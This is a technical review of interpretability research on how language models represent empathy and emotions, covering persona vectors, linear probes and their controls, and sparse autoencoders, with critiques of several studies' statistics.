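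The remaining option is to average activations over the tokens the model writes. Researchers call directions found this way persona vectors, after a 2025 paper by Runjin Chen and colleagues on traits such as evil and sycophancy. *Persona Matters* (2026) uses a typical version of this method. For each trait, it pairs a system prompt that encourages the trait with one that elicits the opposite, in five wordings each. The model answers 20 questions under both kinds of prompt. The vector at each layer is the average activation over replies with the trait minus the average over replies without it.

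A model doesn't always follow its system prompt, so some versions of the method check the replies before using them. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), which looked for a direction for altruism, used a language model to rate each reply from 0 to 100. It kept a pair only if the reply meant to be altruistic scored at least 50 and the other scored below 50. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) kept only replies that scored above 50 on both coherence and strength of the trait.

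Like this recipe, Cadile's method uses opposed system prompts, but other models wrote the text. The resulting direction therefore captures how a model such as Phi-3 represents empathic text by Claude or GPT-4 Turbo while processing it. It may not be the direction that distinguishes Phi-3's own empathic replies from its cold ones.

Jisun compared directions for reading and writing Recognition, the paper's name for the EPITOME mechanism Interpretations. The reading direction came from exchanges with strong and absent Interpretations. For the writing direction, each model continued 50 exchanges of each type, and Jisun averaged the activations over its replies. The cosine between the two directions was 0.20 in Llama, 0.13 in Gemma and 0.18 in Qwen. For Resonance (warmth), it was about 0.

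Jisun describes the directions as nearly orthogonal, and for most purposes they are. Llama's two directions have a cosine of 0.20, so moving an activation one unit along one moves it only 0.2 units along the other. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value, so Llama's two overlap more than unrelated directions would, at least if activations were spread evenly over the space.

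Jisun's experiment is weak evidence that models represent the empathy they read and the empathy they write separately. The model wrote every reply under the same system prompt, which told it to be an empathetic counselor, and the groups differed only in the preceding exchange. No one checked whether the replies in the "high" group showed more understanding. If all the replies were about equally empathic, the second direction would mostly reflect leftover differences in context, and its cosine with any real empathy direction would be small. A filter like the one in *Persona Vectors in Games* would make the comparison much more informative.

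### Near-perfect detection in three models

Cadile reports the highest detection scores of any of these studies. The models were Phi-3, Qwen2.5-7B and Dolphin, a version of Llama-3.1-8B without the usual safety training. These are the AUROCs on 15 held-out pairs of responses:

| Layer | Phi-3 | Qwen | Dolphin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.991 | 0.791 | 0.996 |
| 12 | 1.000 | 0.964 | 0.996 |
| 16 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.982 |
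| 20 | 0.973 | 0.991 | 0.969 |
| 24 | 0.960 | 0.964 | 0.969 |

There are too few data to support Cadile's interpretation that the peaks at layers 8 to 16 suggest middle layers capture meaning and deeper layers add task-specific variation. Fifteen responses of each type make 225 comparisons, so Phi-3's fall from 1.000 at layer 12 to 0.996 at layer 16 reflects a single comparison. The fall to 0.960 at layer 24 reflects nine, and since each response takes part in 15 comparisons, one odd response could account for all nine. Only Qwen's layer 8 is clearly worse than the rest, with 20 of the 30 responses on the right side of the threshold. Cadile also chose each model's best layer using the same scores that the paper reports for it, which favors layers that happened to do well on these 15 pairs.

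The gap between the two groups' average projections shows a very different trend. In Phi-3 it rises at every step, from 2.61 at layer 8 to 35.75 at layer 24, which looks as if the model's representation of empathy gets much stronger with depth. But a gap means little without the spread within the groups, so it helps to divide by the pooled spread (the square root of the average of the two groups' variances), which gives Cohen's d:

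| Phi-3 layer | Gap between averages | Pooled spread | Gap ÷ spread (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.61 | 0.97 | 2.7 |
| 12 | 5.20 | 1.34 | 3.9 |
| 16 | 9.44 | 2.72 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 18.66 | 5.92 | 3.2 |
| 24 | 35.75 | 12.11 | 3.0 |

The gap grew about 14-fold and the spread about 12-fold, so nearly all of the apparent strengthening is a change of scale. Dividing the gap by the spread also helps when comparing models. At layer 8 the raw gap is 5.41 in Qwen and 0.70 in Dolphin, but d is about 1.7 in Qwen and 2.5 in Dolphin.

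Activations tend to get larger with depth because each block adds its output to the residual stream. If the outputs were all the same size and unrelated to one another, the sum of $n$ of them would grow like $\sqrt{n}$, so activations would be only about 1.7 times as large at layer 24 as at layer 8. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that divides the stream by $\sqrt{n}$ to keep its size constant.

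Growth is often faster than that because later blocks write larger outputs. Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, measured growth of about 4.5% per layer over most of GPT2-XL, an older OpenAI model. They suggest that a layer can't easily erase what earlier layers wrote, so models learn to outweigh it with larger outputs. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) also found exponential growth consistently across models.

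### How much fifteen pairs can show

Cadile checked the Phi-3 result at layer 12 against 100 random directions. These separated the empathic responses from the others with an average AUROC of 0.50, as expected, but the standard deviation was 0.24, and about one direction in twenty had an AUROC of 0.857 or more.

Cadile concludes from the comparison that the probe captures something real, because its AUROC of 1.0 is 2.09 standard deviations above the random average (p < 0.05). But AUROC cannot exceed 1.0, so given how widely the random scores vary, no probe could have scored more than 2.09 standard deviations above their average.

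If the two groups of responses differed only by chance, random directions would give AUROCs with a standard deviation of about 0.11 for 15 texts per group. The observed standard deviation is more than twice that, which suggests that the groups differ across much of the activation space, so even a random direction often picks up some of the difference. Cadile's two opposed system prompts could easily cause this, since they would make the responses differ in vocabulary, tone and reasoning. By contrast, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), which looked for a direction that separates test prompts from ordinary use, had 100 test texts per group, and random directions gave AUROCs close to 0.5 at every layer of all six models.

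A better test applies Cadile's directions to a different kind of text. Phi-3 wrote 12 responses to the game scenarios, and Cadile compared their projections onto the directions with human empathy scores of 0, 1 or 2. The correlation at layer 8 was 0.71, which is encouraging, but with 12 responses the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.9.

Cadile then scored the same 12 responses with the directions from the other two models. Agreement was close to zero for Qwen (r = −0.06) and weak for Dolphin (r = 0.18). Qwen's direction correctly classified 5 of the 12 responses as empathic or non-empathic, and Dolphin's correctly classified 7. Cadile's explanation is that each model has its own internal coordinates, so a direction from one is meaningless in another.

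This explanation doesn't seem right. Phi-3, Qwen and Dolphin have activations of different lengths (3,072, 3,584 and 4,096 numbers), so one model's activations can't be projected onto another's direction. Each model must have processed the responses itself and produced its own projections. If all three directions measured empathy, these projections should rank the responses similarly, even though the models use different coordinates. Low agreement therefore suggests that at least two of the directions measure something that accompanied empathy in the contrast pairs but not in Phi-3's responses. The sample is too small to be sure, since the intervals around −0.06 and 0.18 both extend past 0.5.

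Cadile also concludes from Dolphin's high AUROC that models encode empathy independently of safety training. The result shows that Dolphin's activations distinguish the two kinds of response, but the activations of almost any model that can tell compassionate from strategic language would too.

### Empathy scores after a correction for surface wording

Jisun's detection scores are much lower, and they are probably a better estimate of how well these directions detect empathy. The texts are replies from online peer support, where nobody asked the writers to be compassionate or cold, and Jisun also corrects for surface wording.

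The correction has three steps. First, a separate small model turns each text into a sentence embedding, a list of numbers that summarizes the text. A classifier then reduces the embedding to one "surface score" for how empathic the text looks. Second, a regression predicts each text's projection from its surface score. Third, Jisun subtracts the predicted projection from the actual one and calculates d from the remainders. For example, if a text has a projection of 4 and its surface score predicts 3, the value used to calculate d is 1.

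Jisun repeated this over five splits of the data, each time choosing the best layer and fitting the regression on one part, then calculating d on the rest. The last column gives the AUROC that each d would correspond to if the projections were normally distributed.

| Model | Quality | Best layer | d after correction (± spread over splits) | Implied AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Recognition | 16 | 0.99 ± 0.38 | 0.76 |
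| Llama-3.1-8B | Resonance | 5 | 0.67 ± 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2-9b | Recognition | 40 | 1.10 ± 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Gemma-2-9b | Resonance | 12 | 0.86 ± 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Recognition | 18 | 1.08 ± 0.27 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Resonance | 17 | 1.02 ± 0.60 | 0.76 |

Before the correction, the six values of d on held-out text ranged from 1.33 to 2.32, so surface wording accounts for a good part of the separation but not all of it.

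The correction removes both too little and too much. It reduces surface wording to one number, so any difference in style that the number misses stays in the result. Because sentence embeddings also capture meaning, a reply that expresses real understanding will tend to get a high surface score, and the regression then removes some of the empathy that Jisun was looking for. Also, the direction that Jisun later uses for steering is the raw difference of means, so it still contains whatever surface wording contributed.

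In Llama and Gemma, the best layer for warmth comes much earlier than the best layer for understanding, but in Qwen the two are only one layer apart. The exact peaks may not be stable, because the values vary a lot between splits. Each split leaves only about 20 held-out texts per group, so d can vary by around 0.3 from chance alone. If the gap in Llama and Gemma is real, one possible explanation is that a model processes emotional language before it processes what the person is going through.

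### Emotion categories in a smaller model

Bollepally and colleagues have the most data per category, 400 descriptions for each emotion. They count 29 levels in Llama-3.2-3B, from the embeddings (level 0) to the output of the last of its 28 layers. They held back a fifth of the descriptions, chose the best level by cross-validation on the rest, and used the held-out fifth only once. This avoids the selection problem in Cadile's table.

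Accuracy was highest at layer 11, at 65.6% in cross-validation and 63.6% on the held-out descriptions. With 800 held-out descriptions, the margin of error is about three percentage points, so the nine-point advantage over word counts is probably real. But accuracy was similar from layer 8 to layer 17, and a different measure of how far apart the emotions lie peaked at layer 13, so the results support a broad middle region rather than layer 11 specifically.

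The advantage of activations over word counts also depends on which emotions the probe has to tell apart. For furious and grateful, the activations gave 98.0% accuracy and word counts gave 87.5%. For devastated and sad, the figures were 75.5% and 66.7%. For afraid and terrified, the activations did slightly worse than word counts (60.3% against 61.4%), perhaps because people use the two labels for much the same situations.

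Peaks in the middle layers are also common for concepts unrelated to empathy, so a peak there is not evidence that empathy has a special place in the model. For example, *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Bürger and colleagues in which a classifier distinguished true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy at layer 12 of Llama-3-8B.

### What each control rules out

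A high detection score can have several uninteresting causes, and each of the usual controls addresses only some of them.

| Control | Explanation it rules out | Explanation it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | Any direction would separate these texts equally well | The direction tracks some other difference between the groups |
| Deleting keywords | The score depends on the deleted words | Other words or the general style give the label away |
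| Word-count classifier | The activations add nothing to the words themselves | The extra information concerns topic or style |
| Arbitrary labels | The probe can learn almost any labeling | The direction tracks something that goes along with empathy |
| Surface regression | One summary of the wording explains the score | The summary misses part of the wording |

Keyword deletion is probably the weakest of the five, because the researcher has to guess the relevant words. In Phi-3, deleting Cadile's 41 words reduced the gap between the groups only from 5.2 to 4.7. A word-count classifier instead learns which words distinguish the groups, and it can do well on social traits. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) trained one to detect sycophantic replies from Llama-3.1-8B and the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Its AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.97, only 0.01 to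 0.08 below that of the probes on activations. Cadile didn't run this control, and a word-count classifier might well have matched the probes' near-perfect scores on Cadile's pairs.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced the control with arbitrary labels in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They studied probes that identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so "dog" might always have tag 17. Since the tags follow no pattern, a probe can learn them only by memorizing each word's tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one.

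A linear probe on ELMo's first layer got 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network got 97.3% on the real task but also 92.8% on the random tags, a selectivity of only 4.5 points, so its high accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on the second layer (96.6%) but more selective (31.4 points), so the two measures rank the layers differently. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer. If the same holds for empathy, the layer with the highest score may just be the one where emotional words are easiest to recognize.

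*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes the random task because it always gives a word the same tag, whereas a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English. The best strategy for the random task is therefore pure memorization, which makes the task a poor imitation of language.

In a similar-looking test, Bollepally and colleagues shuffled the emotion labels of the training texts and then tested the probe against the true labels, where it scored 10.6%. Any probe should score about 10% on this test unless information has leaked between the training and test texts, so the result doesn't measure how much the probe could memorize.

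A more recent variant would suit empathy better. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning would work when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which keeps the effect of position but removes any other link between activations and labels. The probes' AUROC was higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.263 in Qwen2.5-7B.

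The equivalent for empathy would be to group the EPITOME posts by topic and shuffle the empathy labels among the replies within each topic. A probe that detects only the topic of the post would score as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones.

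## Splitting activations into sparse features and matching them across layers

Researchers used labels to find every direction in the previous section, but they train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) without them. From a model's activations on a very large amount of ordinary text, the SAE learns a dictionary of thousands of units, each tied to a recurring pattern. Researchers name the units afterwards. If the model has a pattern for empathy, one of the units might correspond to it even though nobody defined empathy in advance.

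### What a sparse autoencoder does

An SAE is a small neural network with two parts. The encoder turns an activation $h$ into a much longer list $z$ in which almost every number is zero, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from $z$. Shu, Singh and ElSherief (2026), in *From Syntax to Emotion*, a study of how models recognize emotions, write the two steps as

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

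ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each number in $z$ belongs to one unit, and the unit fires when its number is above zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one unit's decoder vector, the direction that the unit adds to the rebuilt activation when it fires. Training adjusts the weights to minimize

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2^2 + \beta \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The other term sums how strongly the units fire, and $\beta$ sets the size of this penalty. Without the penalty, a dictionary with more units than the activation has positions could reconstruct every activation perfectly from arbitrary mixtures of units. The penalty pushes training toward dictionaries that reconstruct each activation from a handful of units.

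Suppose activations had two numbers, where the first rises with sadness and the second with talk of pets. A dictionary of three units has the decoder vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), with $b_{\text{dec}} = 0$ and

$$W_{\text{enc}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -2 & 1 \\ 2 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b_{\text{enc}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0 \\ -7 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the message about the dead dog has the activation (3, 4). The encoder computes (−1, −2, 5), and ReLU turns this into (0, 0, 5). The decoder then returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). The reconstruction is perfect, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The sadness and pets units could have reconstructed the same activation by firing at 3 and 4, but the loss would then be 0.1 × 7 = 0.7. So training favors a dedicated "pet loss" unit. For a sad message without a pet, (3, 0), only the sadness unit fires, and for a cheerful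 message about a pet, (0, 4), only the pets unit does.

Real dictionaries are far larger, and they always reconstruct activations with some error. Llama Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, includes dictionaries of 32,768 units for activations of 4,096 numbers. Llama Scope and Gemma Scope, the equivalent for Google's Gemma 2 models, use a variant called JumpReLU, in which each unit fires only above its own learned threshold.

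A difference of means always returns a direction for the contrast the researcher chose, whereas an SAE returns tens of thousands of directions, none of which has to match empathy. An SAE also gives each unit one vector for detecting a pattern and another for writing it, and these can differ, as they do for the pet loss unit above.

### Looking for an empathy unit

Researchers usually begin the search by comparing how often each unit fires on high-empathy and low-empathy text. With 32,768 units, a test with a 5% false-positive rate would pick out about 1,600 by chance, so they need a much stricter threshold or a second set of texts to check the results. Units that rarely fire are also hard to test. A unit that fires on 0.018% of ordinary tokens would fire about once in 100 replies of 50 tokens each. Unless it fires much more often on empathic text, researchers can't tell from a sample of that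 size whether it is linked to empathy.

The researcher then reads the passages on which a candidate fires most strongly. Thousands of units are too many to check by hand, so a language model usually reads the passages and writes a short label. These passages can be misleading. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) found in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that the same neuron could seem to represent different concepts depending on which text collection the passages came from. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives the example of a unit that researchers took to mean "God", though it might also fire on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text.

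The label therefore needs to be tested on new text. In one common version, a language model given only the label predicts where the unit will fire, and the researcher compares the prediction with the unit's real activations. For empathy, the new text should include kind replies that share no vocabulary with the top passages, because testing on similar passages would mostly confirm that the unit fires on text like the top passages.

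The tokens that the unit promotes are another clue. Multiplying the unit's decoder vector by the matrix that turns final activations into token scores gives the tokens that the unit would make more likely if later layers did not change its effect. They do, so the list is least informative for units in early layers. Like this method, *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) works from the weights instead of example text.

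Finally, the researcher switches the unit off while the model writes, by subtracting $z_i f_i$ from the activation at each token, where $z_i$ is the unit's value and $f_i$ its decoder vector. Replacing the whole activation with the SAE's reconstruction would be simpler, but then the reconstruction error would also change the replies. This step often shows that a unit with a good label is not useful. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) concerns units whose labels, taken from their top passages, describe when they fire but not what they change. Shu and colleagues probably found one in Gemma-2-2B, where a unit labelled "punctuation and formatting in the text" is among those that most affect the score for anger.

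### Three units in GPT-2 small

Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogs SAE units, lists several with empathy labels for GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019. Each SAE has 24,576 units.

| Unit | Automatic label | Most promoted tokens | Fires on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 2, no. 2261 | empathy and remorse-related words | empathy, GOODMAN, empath, bracelet | 0.009% of tokens |
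| Layer 4, no. 42 | words related to empathy and altruism | athetic, empathy, beings, empath | 0.018% |
| Layer 4, no. 25 | showing compassion, or the word "sympathetic" | sympathetic, sympath, sympathy, antagonist | 0.013% |

The percentages come from about 3.1 million tokens of web text, so each unit fired between 280 and 570 times. Unit 25 has two labels because two language models described it differently. GPT-3.5 Turbo described words about understanding and showing compassion, and GPT-4o mini described the word "sympathetic" and related terms. The token list on Neuronpedia fits the narrower label better. "Sympathetic" scores 1.12 and the next token scores 0.81. The list also includes "nervous" and "antagonist", which relate to the sympathetic nervous system and the drugs that act on it.

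The lists for the other two units are weaker evidence than they look. Unit 42 promotes "empathy" by 0.77, but it suppresses fragments such as "ORN" and "Lago", which have no obvious connection with anything, by 0.71. On the Neuronpedia page for the layer-2 unit, "empathy" scores 0.91 and the next token, "GOODMAN", scores 0.83. The relevant word ranks near the top, but only slightly above what appears to be noise.

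None of this shows that the units respond to kind behavior. A simple test would compare "The house must feel very quiet", which expresses understanding without any empathy word, with "The survey measured empathy among nurses", which contains the word without expressing empathy. A unit for kind behavior should activate only on the first sentence. Neuronpedia's pages don't include a test like this, and their contents suggest that these units respond to the words. That would be unsurprising at layers 2 and 4 of a model trained to continue web text, not to act as an assistant.

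The way SAEs work is also a reason to expect features that respond to particular words. An ordinary SAE reconstructs one token's activation at a time, and much of that activation concerns the token itself, whereas expressing understanding of somebody usually takes a whole reply. The June 2026 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* describes SAEs trained on activations averaged over a whole turn of conversation. This approach suits a quality such as empathy better, although Anthropic presents the work as preliminary.

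### Linking units at different layers

Each layer has its own dictionary, and the numbering is arbitrary, so unit 42 at layer 4 has no connection with unit 42 at layer 5. To follow a concept through the model, researchers have to match units across layers.

The matching method that takes the least compute is comparing decoder vectors. All layers share the residual stream, so directions at different layers are comparable, and a cosine near 1 means that two features write in almost the same direction. Because the researcher picks the best of thousands of candidates, the cosine needs to be compared with the best match expected by chance. In GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 numbers, the closest of 24,576 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.15. A high cosine shows that the direction exists at both layers, but not that any layer between them used it. Two features can also be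 connected despite a low cosine, if the model rewrites the concept in a new direction.

Matching units by when they fire avoids that last problem. The researcher runs the same text through both dictionaries and checks whether the two units fire on the same tokens. But units that fire together may just respond to the same input. A unit for the word "sorry" and a unit for sympathy would correlate strongly in peer-support data, even if neither affected the other.

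Instead of matching dictionaries afterwards, researchers can train a single dictionary on several layers at once. Anthropic researchers introduced this in 2024 as a crosscoder:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_l W_{\text{enc}}^{l} h^{l} + b\Big), \qquad \hat h^{l} = W_{\text{dec}}^{l}\, z + b^{l}$$

Each unit in a crosscoder has one value in $z$ and a separate decoder vector for each layer. If a unit's decoder vectors have lengths of 0.1 at layer 5, 0.9 at layer 12 and 0.8 at layer 20, the pattern is nearly absent early on and present from the middle of the model. This shows where a concept appears more directly than matching features across layers does. But a crosscoder reconstructs activations without explaining how the model produced them.

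A cross-layer transcoder replaces part of the model's computation. Its units read the residual stream at one layer and learn to predict the output of the feed-forward blocks at that layer and all later ones. Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic used such units in 2025 to draw attribution graphs. Each graph covers a single prompt and has arrows from each active unit to the later units it directly raises or lowers, ending at the word the model is about to write. In the fictional conversation, a graph might run from "died" through units for pets and loss to "sorry".

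An attribution graph describes the substitute network, so researchers have to check it by intervening in the original one. It takes the attention pattern as given, so it doesn't explain why the model attended to "died". It also covers only one prompt at a time. In a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic researchers estimated that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applies the method to a case where the right answer is already known, which is a sensible precaution because no one knows the right answer for empathy.

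The most direct evidence that units at different layers are linked comes from switching off the earlier unit in the original model and recording how much the later one changes. Shu and colleagues used this method to study emotion.

### How three models name an emotion

No published study appears to have used an SAE to look for empathy in a language model's layers. The closest study by subject, *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026), applied an SAE with 128 units to 16,975 messages that people had written, and did not examine a model's layers. It classified 27% of the messages as cognitive empathy, 25% as affective empathy, 26% as motivational empathy (care and willingness to help) and 22% as missteps such as unsolicited advice. The studies closest in method look at emotions.

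Shu and colleagues studied Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using public SAEs for every layer. They collected 9,870 texts whose writers had labeled their own emotion as anger, joy, sadness, fear, surprise or disgust. They put each text into the prompt "In this text: [text], the emotion implied is:" and recorded which SAE units fired at the final token. For each emotion, they kept the 5% of units with the highest average activation. They then grouped the units' automatic labels into 82 topics and had GPT-4o mini sort the topics into syntax, concepts and emotion.

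In the April 2026 version, units about syntax appeared first, then units about concepts, and emotion units appeared only in the late layers. One example describes an airplane that hits heavy turbulence and suddenly drops. In Gemma-2-2B, a unit about stunts and action sequences fired at layer 16 and affected a unit about evacuations at layer 17, which in turn affected a fear unit at layer 18. The chain ended at the last layer with a unit for intense reactions of fear and horror.

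Bollepally and colleagues found that a probe read emotions best in the middle layers. Shu and colleagues explain such results by proposing that the middle layers hold concepts associated with emotions, such as evacuations, and that explicit emotion comes later. That may be right, but their prompt would also produce this pattern because the next word after "the emotion implied is:" is an emotion word, and the late layers form the model's prediction of the next word. Their late units may partly represent the answer "fear" that the model is about to give. A later version of their study covers seven models and no longer relies on the three phases.

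The researchers switched off each candidate unit, measured how much the score of the corresponding emotion word changed, and kept the 5% with the largest changes. This left 105 units in Gemma-2-2B, 256 in Gemma-2-9B and 92 in Llama. These totals depend partly on the cut-offs, so the distribution across emotions is more informative. In all three models, each late unit counts for about two emotions on average. Gemma-2-2B has 36 late units for joy and 31 for anger but only 19 for disgust. The disgust units have labels that mention things like negative sentiment and emotional turmoil, but none mentions disgust.

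They then multiplied the activation of each of these units by its own learned factor, where a factor of 1 leaves the unit unchanged. Training rewarded correct labels, predictions on ordinary text close to the original model's, and factors near 1. In the table, F1 combines how often the model is right when it names an emotion with the share of that emotion's cases it finds, averaged over the six emotions. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

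| Model | F1, plain prompt | F1, six examples in the prompt | F1, rescaled units | Perplexity, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 17.58, 17.49 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 13.25, 14.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 11.49, 12.41 |

Rescaling the same number of random units changed nothing. Rescaling the most active units gave 0.62, 0.66 and 0.69, so in Llama the causal selection added almost nothing. Only 26 factors moved by more than 10%. In Gemma-2-2B, the late units alone raised F1 to 0.63, compared with 0.56 for the early units and 0.57 for the middle units. Training on five examples per emotion gave an F1 of 0.64, compared with 0.63 for 400 examples.

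Multiplying a unit's activation has no effect when the activation is zero, so the method can only reweight evidence already present in the model's activations. In Gemma-2-2B the F1 for disgust rose from 0.28 to 0.68, which is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that the model represents disgust only weakly. Its activations seem to distinguish disgust reasonably well, but its answers make poor use of them. A probe on the units supports this reading, with accuracy above 90% in the late layers, although it used a different measure and test set.

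In the seven-model version, average F1 rose from 0.603 to 0.699, and all seven models improved. The gains were still 0.08 to 0.13 on texts without the words that most strongly indicated the label. But with three other wordings of the prompt, the average gain was only about 0.05, and one model, the chat-tuned version of Gemma 3 12B, got worse (0.64 to 0.61). About half of the improvement therefore seems specific to the prompt the researchers used to train the factors.

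They also tested the link between adjacent layers. They removed the selected units at one layer, which lowered the emotion word's score, and then restored the selected units at the next layer to their original values. This recovered 91% of the loss for fear, 65% for disgust and between 76% and 80% for the other four emotions, which shows that the next layer's units carry most of the effect. But it may not show that the next layer computed anything, because if the two sets of units write similar directions, restoring the later set puts back what the researchers had removed.

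### Twenty-six emotions at three depths

In *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used SAEs at layers 9, 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B and layers 7, 15 and 23 of Llama-3-8B, about a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each chat model. They tried two dictionary sizes at each depth. Their 26 emotions include "empathic pain", the closest either study comes to empathy.

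Wu and colleagues used word associations to find a set of units for each emotion. The associations came from a large survey in which people gave the words that came to mind for a cue such as "joy". For each emotion, Wu and colleagues took the ten associated words whose unit activations were most similar to those of the emotion's name, and collected every unit that fired on any of the ten. They merged the 26 sets into an "emotion space" for English and another for Chinese.

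These spaces are very broad. With the smaller dictionary at layer 9 of Gemma, the English space has 8,249 units, about half of the 16,384 available, so it must include many units about spelling, grammar and topic. This breadth also makes one of the main findings less surprising. The units common to the English and Chinese spaces predicted how pleasant or arousing people find a word about as well as the full dictionary did, and better than the units in neither space. Wu and colleagues had chosen these units because they fire on emotion words, so they were likely to do well.

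Wu and colleagues also found that the units are arranged by pleasantness and arousal, the two main dimensions in psychological theories of emotion. They saw this after compressing the units into three dimensions with a method that used the emotion labels as a guide, so some of the neat grouping comes from the labels.

The study is less informative about depth than its design suggests. When predicting ratings, Wu and colleagues pooled results over all layers and dictionary sizes. For the main analyses and steering, they chose layer 9 in Gemma and layer 7 in Llama because the SAE's reconstruction harmed the model's predictions least at those layers. That is a good reason to trust those two dictionaries, but it doesn't show where emotion is strongest.

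For steering, they reduced each emotion to about 40 units in Gemma and about 4 in Llama, and added the sum of those units' decoder vectors to the activations. The models wrote one sentence for each of 400 neutral words. A classifier's score for the intended emotion rose steadily as the steering strength increased from 0 to 20, for all six basic emotions in both models. Empathic pain was not one of the six. For the wider range of emotions, the evidence is example answers from Gemma. One answer, steered toward anger, calls a moving painting "an insult". Another, steered toward amusement, has a disappointed customer say "Maybe they'll restock!", which sounds more hopeful than amused.

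*How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (2026) also edits emotion units at the output of one chosen layer. None of the three studies steers toward empathy.

### Where the dictionaries fail

In the toy dictionary above, the sadness unit does not fire on the message about the dog because the pet loss unit already accounts for the whole activation. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) reports the same effect in real models. A unit that seemed to detect words beginning with S failed on "short" because a unit specific to "short" represented that information instead. A researcher monitoring a sympathy unit could therefore miss sympathy in situations common enough to have their own units, and bereavement is probably one of them.

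A related problem is splitting, in which one unit is replaced by several narrower ones as the dictionary grows. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Anthropic researchers found that one unit for base64, a way of encoding data as text, became three in a larger dictionary. Shu and colleagues found a similar division by meaning when they grouped the texts that most strongly activated the joy units. Some concerned achievements, such as a university acceptance, and others concerned experiences, such as singing with friends. Disgust divided into contamination, such as spoiled food, and bad behavior. A larger dictionary might have separate units for comforting the bereaved and the ill, and none for comfort in general.

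The number of empathy units depends on the size of the SAE as well as on the model. Leask and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained a further SAE on an SAE's decoder vectors and broke a unit for Einstein into parts such as "scientist" and "Germany". Even at a fixed size, the units found depend on the random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,072 units on the same activations from Llama 3 8B and found that only about 30% of the units recurred when the starting weights changed. An empathy unit should therefore turn up in a second SAE before anyone treats it as part of the model.

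A unit can also miss cases that its label covers. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tests for this by having a language model write new passages that resemble a unit's top examples, then checking whether the unit fires on them. Many units with clear labels often failed to fire, and units in larger dictionaries were less reliable on average. Labelers usually look only at passages where a unit fired, so they don't see these misses.

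The dictionary also leaves out part of the model's activations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists high reconstruction error among the main weaknesses of the method. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the output of a 16-million-unit SAE, and the model then predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computation. If some of a model's empathy lies in the part the SAE leaves out, none of the SAE's units will represent it.

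Simpler methods often do better than SAEs on practical tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) compared probes on SAE units with ordinary probes on 113 datasets, including ones with few examples or noisy labels. The SAE probes did better on some datasets but had no consistent advantage. In AxBench, a benchmark for finding and steering concepts in Gemma 2 models, a difference of means was among the best ways to detect a concept and a plain prompt was the best way to steer, while SAEs were not competitive at either. Google DeepMind's interpretability team also found in early 2025 that plain probes beat SAE units at spotting harmful requests. That December it announced, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, that it had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change, describes a case where the method that worked was subtracting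 the activations of one prompt from those of another.

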